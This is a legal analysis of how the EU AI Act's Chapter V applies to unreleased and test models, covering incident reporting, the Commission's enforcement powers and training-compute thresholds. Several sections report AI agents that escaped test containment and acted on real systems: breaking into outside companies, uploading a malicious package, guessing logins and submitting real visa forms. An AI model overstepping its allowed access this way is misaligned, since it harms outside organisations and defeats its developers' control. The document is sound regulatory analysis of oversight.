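Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, argues from three definitions that the duties in Chapter V would not apply to unreleased models. Those duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, and under Article 3(63) a model in pre-release research is not a general-purpose AI model. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, so a developer is not yet the provider of a model it has not released. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution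 or use in the EU, and a company does not do that by running a test on its own computers. The commentary concedes that there is substantial room for other interpretations.

The Act's structure supports this reading. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around market concepts. Gori says experts have yet to agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* raises the same doubt about models that escape testing. It quotes lawyers who argue that the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026).

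Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but a hacking test that reaches the internet by mistake doesn't fit the Act's definition of such testing well, even if the model breaks into a real company. Article 3(57) defines it as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The legislators evidently had planned trials in mind, such as testing a diagnostic tool in a hospital.

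If the duties start at release, the AI Office may still hear about a test incident, but much later. A signatory that releases the model has to take the incident into account in its risk assessment and Model Report. If the signatory shelves the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or never meant to release it, the AI Office may never hear about the incident.

### The argument that duties cover development

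Several parts of the Act would make little sense if it covered models only after their release. The two-week notification period in Article 52, for example, can begin while a model is still in training. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

Recital 115 is the most direct evidence on incident reporting. It says a provider should report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recital 114 similarly says providers should take measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Recitals can't override a clear article, but they help interpret the articles when those support different readings, as they do here.

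The Commission's July 2025 guidelines define a model's lifecycle. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), it begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and continues through all later development, deployment and use. The Code takes the same approach, and its incident-reporting commitment also applies before release.

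This definition affects what counts as a separate model in law. Suppose a company pre-trains a model, sells one version, and then trains another version to be better at hacking. If everything that descends from one pre-training run belongs to one lifecycle, both versions are the same model, which is already on the market, and the company could not treat the hacking version as a separate, unreleased model. The Huxiu commentary observes that developers usually upgrade existing frontier models rather than train new ones from scratch, so this argument could bring many internal models within the Act.

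This is probably the best argument for covering development, because it works within the definition of placing on the market. But the guidelines are not binding, and the argument does not extend to a model from an entirely new pre-training run.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues instead from the Act's purpose, saying that it cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world (MLex, 2026). The argument is strong, because people whose systems an agent attacks suffer the same harm whether or not anyone can buy the model. A court would still have to find support in the Act's articles for applying it to such an agent.

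### The Commission's position

The Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It told MLex, more cautiously, that internal use of a model, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. The Commission plans to assess each incident separately.

The two statements are compatible. The reference to the lifecycle explains when the duties begin for a model that the Act covers, but it doesn't establish that the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. The Commission has said only that the Act "might" cover such a model.

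Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called this "not enough for legal certainty". The criticism is fair, because the Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it cannot wait for the Commission to decide whether the Act applied. A cautious company will report anyway, but the uncertainty gives companies a credible legal reason not to report if they would rather keep quiet.

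On balance, the duties should apply to an unreleased version of a model that is already on the market, and probably to a new model that a company is preparing to release. The company has the stronger argument under the definitions if the model is a research model that comes from a separate training run and that it never intends to release. To apply the duties to such a model, the Commission would have to show that the company's internal use of it amounts to placing it on the market.

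### Models used only inside a company

Apollo Research argues that the research exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company deploys a model, whether externally or internally. On this view, a company could test a new model freely but would lose the exemption once its staff used the model for real work.

Apollo also argues that the Act may apply if people in the EU, including the company's own staff, use the output of an internal system. This argument is more convincing for AI systems than for models. Article 2(1)(c), the rule on output used in the EU, refers only to systems, whereas Chapter V regulates models and depends on their placement on the EU market. If only its staff in California use a model, an American developer could therefore object that it has not placed the model on that market.

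Recital 97 offers a more practical test, because it asks what the company uses the model for. These examples show how it might apply:

| Internal use of an unreleased model | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Summarising staff meetings | Outside the duties, because no product depends on it |
| Checking European customers' accounts for abuse | Within the duties if the service depends on it or it affects customers' rights |
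| Writing code and training data for the next commercial model | Arguable, and more likely within the duties the more the product depends on it |
| Taking a hacking test that stays in its test environment | Outside the duties, as ordinary research |
| Taking a hacking test in which it copies Europeans' personal data from another company | Arguable, because the effect on people's rights is real but accidental |

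The third example may soon matter most. Andrš links the legal question to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often involves models that only their developers use. If an unreleased model does most of the work of building a company's next product, the company will struggle to argue that the model is not essential to that product.

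Internal models also matter for practical reasons. Developers will probably be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, as Arnold and Llerena point out, and their internal models will usually be more capable than those they sell. They may also run these models with fewer safeguards, especially in tests of a model's maximum capabilities. A regulator that sees only released models would therefore miss the combination of high capability and weak safeguards that led to the Hugging Face breach.

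### RubyGems

In May 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software. Independent security researchers revealed this on 11 September. They said the agents targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw, Euractiv reported a week later. OpenAI responded that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

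A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. Soares says the Act required one. That may be too strong, because whether it did depends on facts that OpenAI disputes and on unsettled legal questions.

Euractiv does not identify the model, and the research exemption matters only if the model was unreleased. It is also unclear what harm, if any, the agents caused. If they only downloaded public files, there was no serious incident, even if they had no permission to be online. If they attacked the registry and failed, it was a near miss, which the Code doesn't require companies to report separately. OpenAI would have owed a report only if the agents caused a serious breach or one of the harms listed in the Act.

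If they did, OpenAI could not have waited for proof before reporting. The Code's reporting period starts with a reasonable suspicion, and a detailed public account by security researchers would normally create that suspicion. Even if OpenAI first learned of the problem on 11 September, the five days would have ended on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. OpenAI is better criticised for leaving the AI Office to learn about a disputed incident from others, although the Commission had warned AI developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. A short precautionary report would have done OpenAI little harm, since reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

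### The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations (Fortune, 2026). By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that all four happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

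The configuration error could help Anthropic legally, because the company had planned a simulated test and can argue that it was not testing in real-world conditions. If that argument succeeded, the result would be awkward, because a company that deliberately and carefully tests a system in the real world would have more duties than one that does so by accident.

A Meta model also entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Huxiu commentary identifies the model as Muse Spark. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

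Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has not. Besides the research exemption, Meta can therefore argue that a break-in alone is not a serious incident under the Act. The table shows what each company would have to report under the two readings:

| Incident | Was a released model involved? | Where the harm fell | If duties start at release | If duties cover development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
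| OpenAI and RubyGems | Not established | A public software registry, with the extent of any harm in dispute | A report only if the model was on the market and the harm was serious | A report only if the harm was serious |
| Anthropic's four tests | Depends on whether each Claude version was on the EU market at the time | Outside organisations, and in one case a public software repository | A report only for versions already on the market | A report for each serious breach |
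| Meta's test | Depends on whether the tested version was on the EU market | Another company | No report if the version was unreleased; otherwise only if it caused a harm listed in the Act | A report only if it caused a harm listed in the Act |
| Google's test | Depends on the Gemini version | Three companies | A report only if the version was already on the market | A report if the breaches were serious |

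The table leaves out the victims' location. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't require the harm to occur in the EU, but the Commission evidently considers location relevant. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

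Anthropic disclosed a milder case in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form, but the copy did not load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This was almost certainly not a serious incident under either reading, but it had the same basic cause as the more serious cases, in that a model in a test acted on a real system. Anthropic reported it to the American government without waiting for harm.

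### Guidance, a court ruling or an amendment

The quickest remedy would be new guidance from the Commission. It could state that all versions from one pre-training run count as one model for incident reporting, and explain when internal use amounts to placing a model on the market. Lagodinsky has asked the Commission to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible. Guidance would help companies that want to comply, but a company that disagrees could still challenge it, because the Commission cannot change the definitions in the Act.

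Only the Court of Justice can settle what those definitions mean. A case could arise if the Commission fined a company for failing to report a test incident and the company appealed. That would probably take years, and the ruling might depend on the facts of one incident. The Commission would also risk a ruling confirming that pre-release testing is outside the Act. RubyGems would be a poor first case because OpenAI disputes what happened.

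An amendment would provide the most certainty. Lagodinsky thinks the existing Act should be enough, but told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption covers models that escape their test environments. Parliament and the Council could rewrite the exemption in Article 3(63), but this would apply every Chapter V duty to research models, including documentation duties that make little sense for a short experiment. Adding one reporting duty would be better. It would apply whenever a model above the compute threshold gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whether or not the company has released the model.

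Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies follow their commitments under the Code, which include reporting cyber incidents. This could put useful pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the Code is a way to show compliance with Article 55, so if that article doesn't apply to a model, breaking the Code's reporting commitment has no direct legal consequence.

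A reporting duty would also leave open what the AI Office could do next. Its power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market is of little use if the model was never released there. Pandit also warns that a company can shut down one model and switch to another, so he or she wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams would see internal models directly, but the present Act would hardly require American companies to admit them.

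State rules in the US have a different weakness. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena explain. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Californian officials decided even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In October, a White House task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and began designing a process for these disclosures. If the process covers models in testing, the US government could receive reports that the EU has no clear right to demand.

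### Objections to covering research

Meta complained in 2025 that the Code goes far beyond the scope of the Act. The complaint has some merit for duties before release, because the Code describes them much more explicitly than the Act does. A company can reasonably object to a voluntary code that settles a disputed point of law against it.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act does not account for academic researchers' normal practice of publishing models and code alongside their papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Researchers who do so may be liable, despite the commitment in Recital 25 not to interfere with science. Narrowing the research exemption could increase this risk. However, the compute threshold would protect most academics from a new reporting duty, because very few universities can afford to train a model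 with 10^25 FLOP.

A stronger objection is that reporting duties could discourage testing. A company that must report what it finds in tests could avoid reporting bad results by testing less. Arnold and Llerena, who want more visibility into unreleased models, recognise this problem and propose minimum requirements for risk assessments so that companies cannot skip them. They also suggest confidential, periodic or aggregated reports for most information, and a simple first notice where a full report would distract a company from containing an incident.

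The objection is much weaker for a reporting duty that depends on harm to outsiders. A company that discovered its model was good at hacking would have to file a report only if the model used that ability on someone else's systems. This would reward better containment, because a company could run any number of dangerous tests without filing a report as long as the models stayed inside the test environment.

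## Enforcement: the first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, the Commission used its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI for the first time by sending formal questions to model providers. In the autumn, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the tests in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

The Commission could ask these questions without first settling whether the Act covers a model in testing. Both companies already sell models in the EU, and they must assess the risks of developing those models as well as releasing them. An escape during a test is evidence of how well a company assesses such risks, even if the Act does not cover the model that escaped.

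### From dialogue to recall

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, and the AI Office does so on its behalf. A national authority that wants action against a model has to ask the Commission. Companies that build on a model can file a complaint against its provider under Article 89, and the scientific panel can send a qualified alert under Article 90 if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

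The table lists the Commission's options, from mildest to most severe:

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | Discuss compliance informally and invite the provider to share documents | The provider cooperates |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Require documents and answers by a deadline | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
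| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with help from independent experts | Answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

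According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office says its preferred first tool is "technical compliance dialogues". Officials ask a provider how it meets its duties, and the provider answers voluntarily. If that doesn't resolve the AI Office's concerns, the office can use its formal powers.

When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for false answers. It can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 already require a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance.

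An evaluation under Article 92 lets the AI Office check those answers. Suppose a provider says its safeguards stop customers from using a model for hacking, but sends no convincing test results. After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office could demand access to the model and have outside experts try to get past the safeguards. These experts can come from the scientific panel. Lawfare points out that the access can include source code.

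The most drastic measures under Article 93 are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Restricting a model might mean limiting it to certain customers. Withdrawing it would end new supply, and recalling it would also end existing use. Before requiring any measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

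Article 93 complicates enforcement in safety cases. The Commission's power to require compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but not Article 55. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Its power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition. A court would probably expect an evaluation in both cases, since it would be strange if the Commission could ban a model on less evidence than it needs to demand better safeguards. An evaluation is therefore the natural next step whenever a provider's answers suggest that a model is unsafe.

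### Fines and the right to be heard

A provider can be fined for breaching its duties, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a required measure. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that providers can also be fined for false, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is the same in every case, so lying about a safety problem can lead to as large a fine as the problem itself.

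Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. Three percent of that is about $12 billion, or between €10 billion and €11 billion at that year's exchange rates. The fixed amount of €15 million is the higher limit only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. The 7% maximum that news reports sometimes give applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

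Article 101 doesn't specify whether "turnover" means the legal entity's or the whole corporate group's. This could matter for OpenAI, which has named an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU. The Commission would probably use the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases, but OpenAI could argue in court that only the subsidiary's counts.

Fines will usually be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code.

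Article 94 also gives providers the procedural safeguards in the EU's general law on product inspections. The Commission must give reasons for a measure, explain how the provider can challenge it, and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

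### The August letters

Mätzler dates the first letters to 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used those powers that week, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Other outlets carried the news between 28 August and 1 September. Those dates are most likely when they published or confirmed the story, though some letters may also have gone out later.

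Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by Cornelißen, said one set of questions covered safety and security and the other covered copyright and transparency. Reports differ on who received which set. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, states that more than 30 companies received safety questions and that copyright questions followed. Euractiv reports that the Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models and copyright questions to more than 30 companies.

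Euractiv's version is more plausible. Safety duties under Article 55 apply only to the few providers of systemic-risk models, so it would make little sense to question 30 companies about them. Euractiv's version also fits Mätzler's account, in which those providers received additional questions about Article 55.

The copyright letters went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many had published only a rough summary, and some had published nothing. Article 53 imposes these duties on providers of much smaller models too, so a company on the list of more than 30 isn't necessarily under suspicion over safety.

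Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The Commission uses the same term under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which distinguishes simple requests from formal decisions that compel an answer. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for these letters, in which companies are legally required to respond, and if one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. Mätzler warns that the letters were less simple than their title, and thinks they show that the AI Office expects providers to have already drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with all three of its chapters.

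### Security, external evaluation and monitoring

Virkkunen described the safety questions in more detail on 9 October, in opening remarks to the scientific panel. Constantin reports that they covered three topics. The table combines this account with what Virkkunen told Euractiv in August, and adds the rules related to each topic.

| Topic | What the Commission wanted to know | Duty in the Act | Commitment in the Code |
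|---|---|---|---|
| Security | How the provider stops people or AI from stealing the model, how it protects its physical infrastructure, and whether models run in environments they cannot escape | Adequate cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Protection against theft by insiders and skilled hackers |
| External evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and how the provider acts on safety recommendations from outside | None that mentions outsiders | Testing by qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions |
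| Monitoring of use | How the provider watches what people do with a model after release | Assessing risks from use and tracking serious incidents, Article 55(1)(b) and (c) | Monitoring after release and looking for incidents |

The questions on external evaluation show how the Code can influence enforcement even though it is voluntary. Article 55 doesn't require outside testing, so a provider that has not signed the Code could say it uses no outside evaluators without admitting a breach. But it would then have to show that its own tests are good enough, and the AI Office could reasonably be harder to convince. A signatory giving the same answer would need to explain which of the Code's two exceptions applied.

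The question about escapes also goes beyond the usual meaning of cybersecurity. Most security rules assume an attacker trying to break in. After the Hugging Face breach, the Commission evidently wanted to know whether companies could contain their own models. The Code supports this wider meaning by treating self-copying models as insider threats. But Article 55(1)(d) requires protection "for the model", so a provider could argue that it does not cover protecting other people from the model. The Commission would then have to rely on the broader duty to mitigate systemic risks.

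### The follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

For several weeks, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. On 11 September, Regnier said only that the Commission was in close contact with both. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, notes that the August letters had mainly gone to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Virkkunen had told Euractiv in August that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

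If so, the companies responsible for the most serious known incidents were probably not the first to receive formal questions. This makes some sense, because a regulator needs its formal powers most with companies that are not talking to it. But it meant OpenAI and Anthropic could choose what to share when the Commission had good reason to want everything.

The Commission had changed its approach by October. Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that it had demanded information from both companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The AI Office had judged the documents the companies shared voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews' reporting.

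On 14 October, Virkkunen told the International AI Summit in Dublin that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and repeated the three safety topics without naming any company. She promised to "take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Noovo Info's *L'UE s'inquiète d'une course à l'IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026) adds that she said fierce global competition was leading companies to spend too little time and money testing their models.

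The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further set of questions. The scientific panel contributed to them after its meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, as described in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered all instances in which the companies' models had breached containment, the effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

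Asking about "all instances" is a clever use of Article 91, because it partly fills the gap in the rules on near misses. Once the Commission asks for every breach of containment, OpenAI must include cases like its agents' internet access in May or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. But the information arrives months late, and only because the Commission already knew enough to ask.

The request will work only if the companies and the Commission agree on what a breach of containment is. An agent that uses a search engine during a test that was supposed to be offline has clearly breached containment. It is less clear whether an agent that reads a forbidden file without leaving the test environment has done so. If OpenAI counted only the clear cases and Anthropic counted both, Anthropic could look worse simply because it was more candid. The AI Office would need to give both companies the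 same definition before it compared their totals.

On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet announced any fine, required measure or evaluation under Article 92. Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations into both companies as early as that month. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

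ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, nevertheless had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The AI Office would have to conduct an Article 92 evaluation, so this does not appear to be one, which suggests that the companies granted access voluntarily. A weakness of voluntary arrangements is that the company can decide when to grant access. The headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) points to this problem, and by November both companies had released newer models.

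### Providers that did not sign the Code

A signatory that receives a question about security can refer the AI Office to the Framework and Model Reports it has already sent. A company that has not signed the Code has to explain from the beginning how it complies with the Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that it do so with a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the Code.

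A company that has not signed the Code could follow a different security standard, but it would have to explain which attackers that standard is designed to stop. If the standard protects only against weaker attackers than the Code specifies, the company would need to argue that this is adequate for its model. In practice, the Code is likely to become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

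Not signing has one advantage for the company, because the Commission cannot hold it to the Code's specific measures and has to argue from the vaguer terms of Article 55. However, Lawfare notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. They also have no commitments under the Code that could reduce a fine.

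The table shows the position of the most important providers that have signed only part of the Code or none of it, assuming that they have systemic-risk models on the EU market. It is based on the Commission's current list of signatories.

| Provider | What it signed | What it must prove by other means | How easily the Commission can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing | Compliance with Articles 53 and 55 | Easily, because it has subsidiaries and large revenues in the EU |
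| xAI | The Safety and Security chapter | Transparency and copyright | Fairly easily, through its European business |
| Alibaba | Nothing | Compliance with Articles 53 and 55 | Fairly easily, because it sells cloud services in Europe |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Nothing | Compliance with Articles 53 and 55 | With difficulty if they have few assets in the EU |

xAI's partial signature splits its position. On the three safety topics, the AI Office can hold it to the same Code as OpenAI. On copyright, its decision not to sign the relevant chapter gives the Commission an obvious reason to ask about its approach. It is not publicly known whether Meta received one of the August letters, because the Commission has not published a list of recipients and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked.

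Virkkunen has confirmed that the Commission also sent requests to Chinese companies, but did not name them. Such companies must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who has to cooperate with the AI Office and hand over documents on request. If a company breaks the law by not appointing one, the Commission has nobody in the EU to contact.

Fines are also harder to collect from a company with no assets in the EU. Restricting its model would be the stronger threat, especially if it earns money from European customers through an app or an API. This works much less well if the company has published the model's weights, and a recall would then be mostly symbolic. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, and a European cloud company can keep offering the model to its customers. Article 93 allows the Commission to make demands of the provider, which such a cloud company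 usually isn't.

This gives the Commission a practical reason to seek cooperation from Chinese developers before it threatens them.

### Is enforcement too slow?

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, thinks enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-moving technology. According to *New York Times* interviews that Uuk summarises, staff and budget shortages and fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation.

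In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made more specific demands in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell supported the letter. The groups ask the Commission to follow its information requests with whatever further steps it needs, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

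The Commission has good reason to prefer dialogue. Nobody has yet tested terms like "adequate" in court, and informal discussions can settle technical misunderstandings without months of legal correspondence. Virkkunen told Reuters that regulators were advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take. Advice that leads a company to test its next model properly does more for safety than a fine for the previous one. Binding commitments under Article 93 could have a similar effect if they are specific. For example, the Commission could easily check whether a company had kept a promise to run all hacking tests without internet access, but not whether it had kept a promise to improve its safety culture.

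Lawfare compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Lawfare argues that they still made platforms take the rules more seriously. If the Commission opens investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December, it will have moved about as quickly as it did under the Digital Services Act.

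That comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI models change much faster than social networks. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening its case. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten days after the first information requests went out, and GPT-6.2 Astra before the Commission had finished assessing the replies to its later questions. A penalty in 2028 for the Hugging Face breach might deter future carelessness, but it would come too late to affect the models people are using today.

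The critics are therefore right about the priority, though fines are the wrong place to start. A fine requires proof of an intentional or negligent breach, and in these cases it could also lead to a long dispute about whether the Act covers models in testing. The AI Office can evaluate a model without a finding of wrongdoing, and it can choose one that is unquestionably on the market. The Office could examine GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, and compare the results with OpenAI's Model Report. This would also address the open letter's complaint about self-declarations.

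The Commission may already have met the legal condition for evaluating a model. Article 92 allows an evaluation if information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the formal requests count as such information, but documents they shared voluntarily would not. If the answers leave important gaps, the Commission can move directly to testing. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the answers are complete.

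## Smaller developers: Apertus, Mistral and the compute threshold

In August, the Commission asked far more companies about copyright than about safety. A company's duties depend mostly on how much computation it used to train its model, and hardly at all on the company's size. Microsoft has only the basic duties for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. A start-up with 40 employees could have the same safety duties as OpenAI if it trained a model on enough rented chips.

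Two European models are close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Apertus, a public model from Switzerland, is somewhat below it. Mistral Large 4, the flagship of the French company Mistral, is probably at or above it.

### Estimating training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

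training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports training the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63% of the threshold. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a further 2 trillion tokens of training for the version released in July 2026, which raises the total to about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

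Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, nearly four times the threshold. The estimate is based on Meta's own figures of 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens.

Apertus and Llama 3.1 are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are sparse and use only a fraction, so for them the formula should count only the active parameters. Mistral launched a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and says the model has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral does not appear to have published the number of training tokens, so the formula can't give the model's total training compute. It does show that the model would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens, twice as many as Apertus 1.5 was trained on.

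The Commission's guidelines also accept estimates based on hardware. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 3,800 of them running at full speed for 60 days would perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of that. The total would be about 2 × 10^25 at 40% of full speed and about 10^25 at 20%.

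The higher figure would imply about 67 trillion tokens, which is a lot even for a large developer, so the actual figure may well be closer to the lower one. Mistral trained the model for another three weeks before publishing the weights, and that compute also counts toward the threshold. Large 4 is more likely above the threshold than below it, but only Mistral has the data to confirm this.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of the threshold |
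|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024, sparse) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B (2025, dense) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026, dense) | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026, sparse) | 49 billion | Not known | 1–2 × 10^25, from hardware | 100–200% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024, dense) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

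The number of chips is a poor guide to training compute. Apertus was trained on up to 4,096 chips, slightly more than Mistral used, but Mistral's were newer and much faster.

### What counts towards the total

Recital 111 of the Act counts all the computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The formula covers only the main training run, so it gives a minimum for this total.

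The total also grows when a developer updates its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, confirms that the original developer's changes never create a new model. This could affect the Apertus team, which plans regular updates over the coming years, according to CSCS (2026). If each update adds another 2 trillion tokens to the same 70-billion-parameter model, the fourth update after version 1.5 will cross the threshold. The universities would then have to meet every systemic-risk duty, even though the model would have no more parameters than the one they released in 2025.

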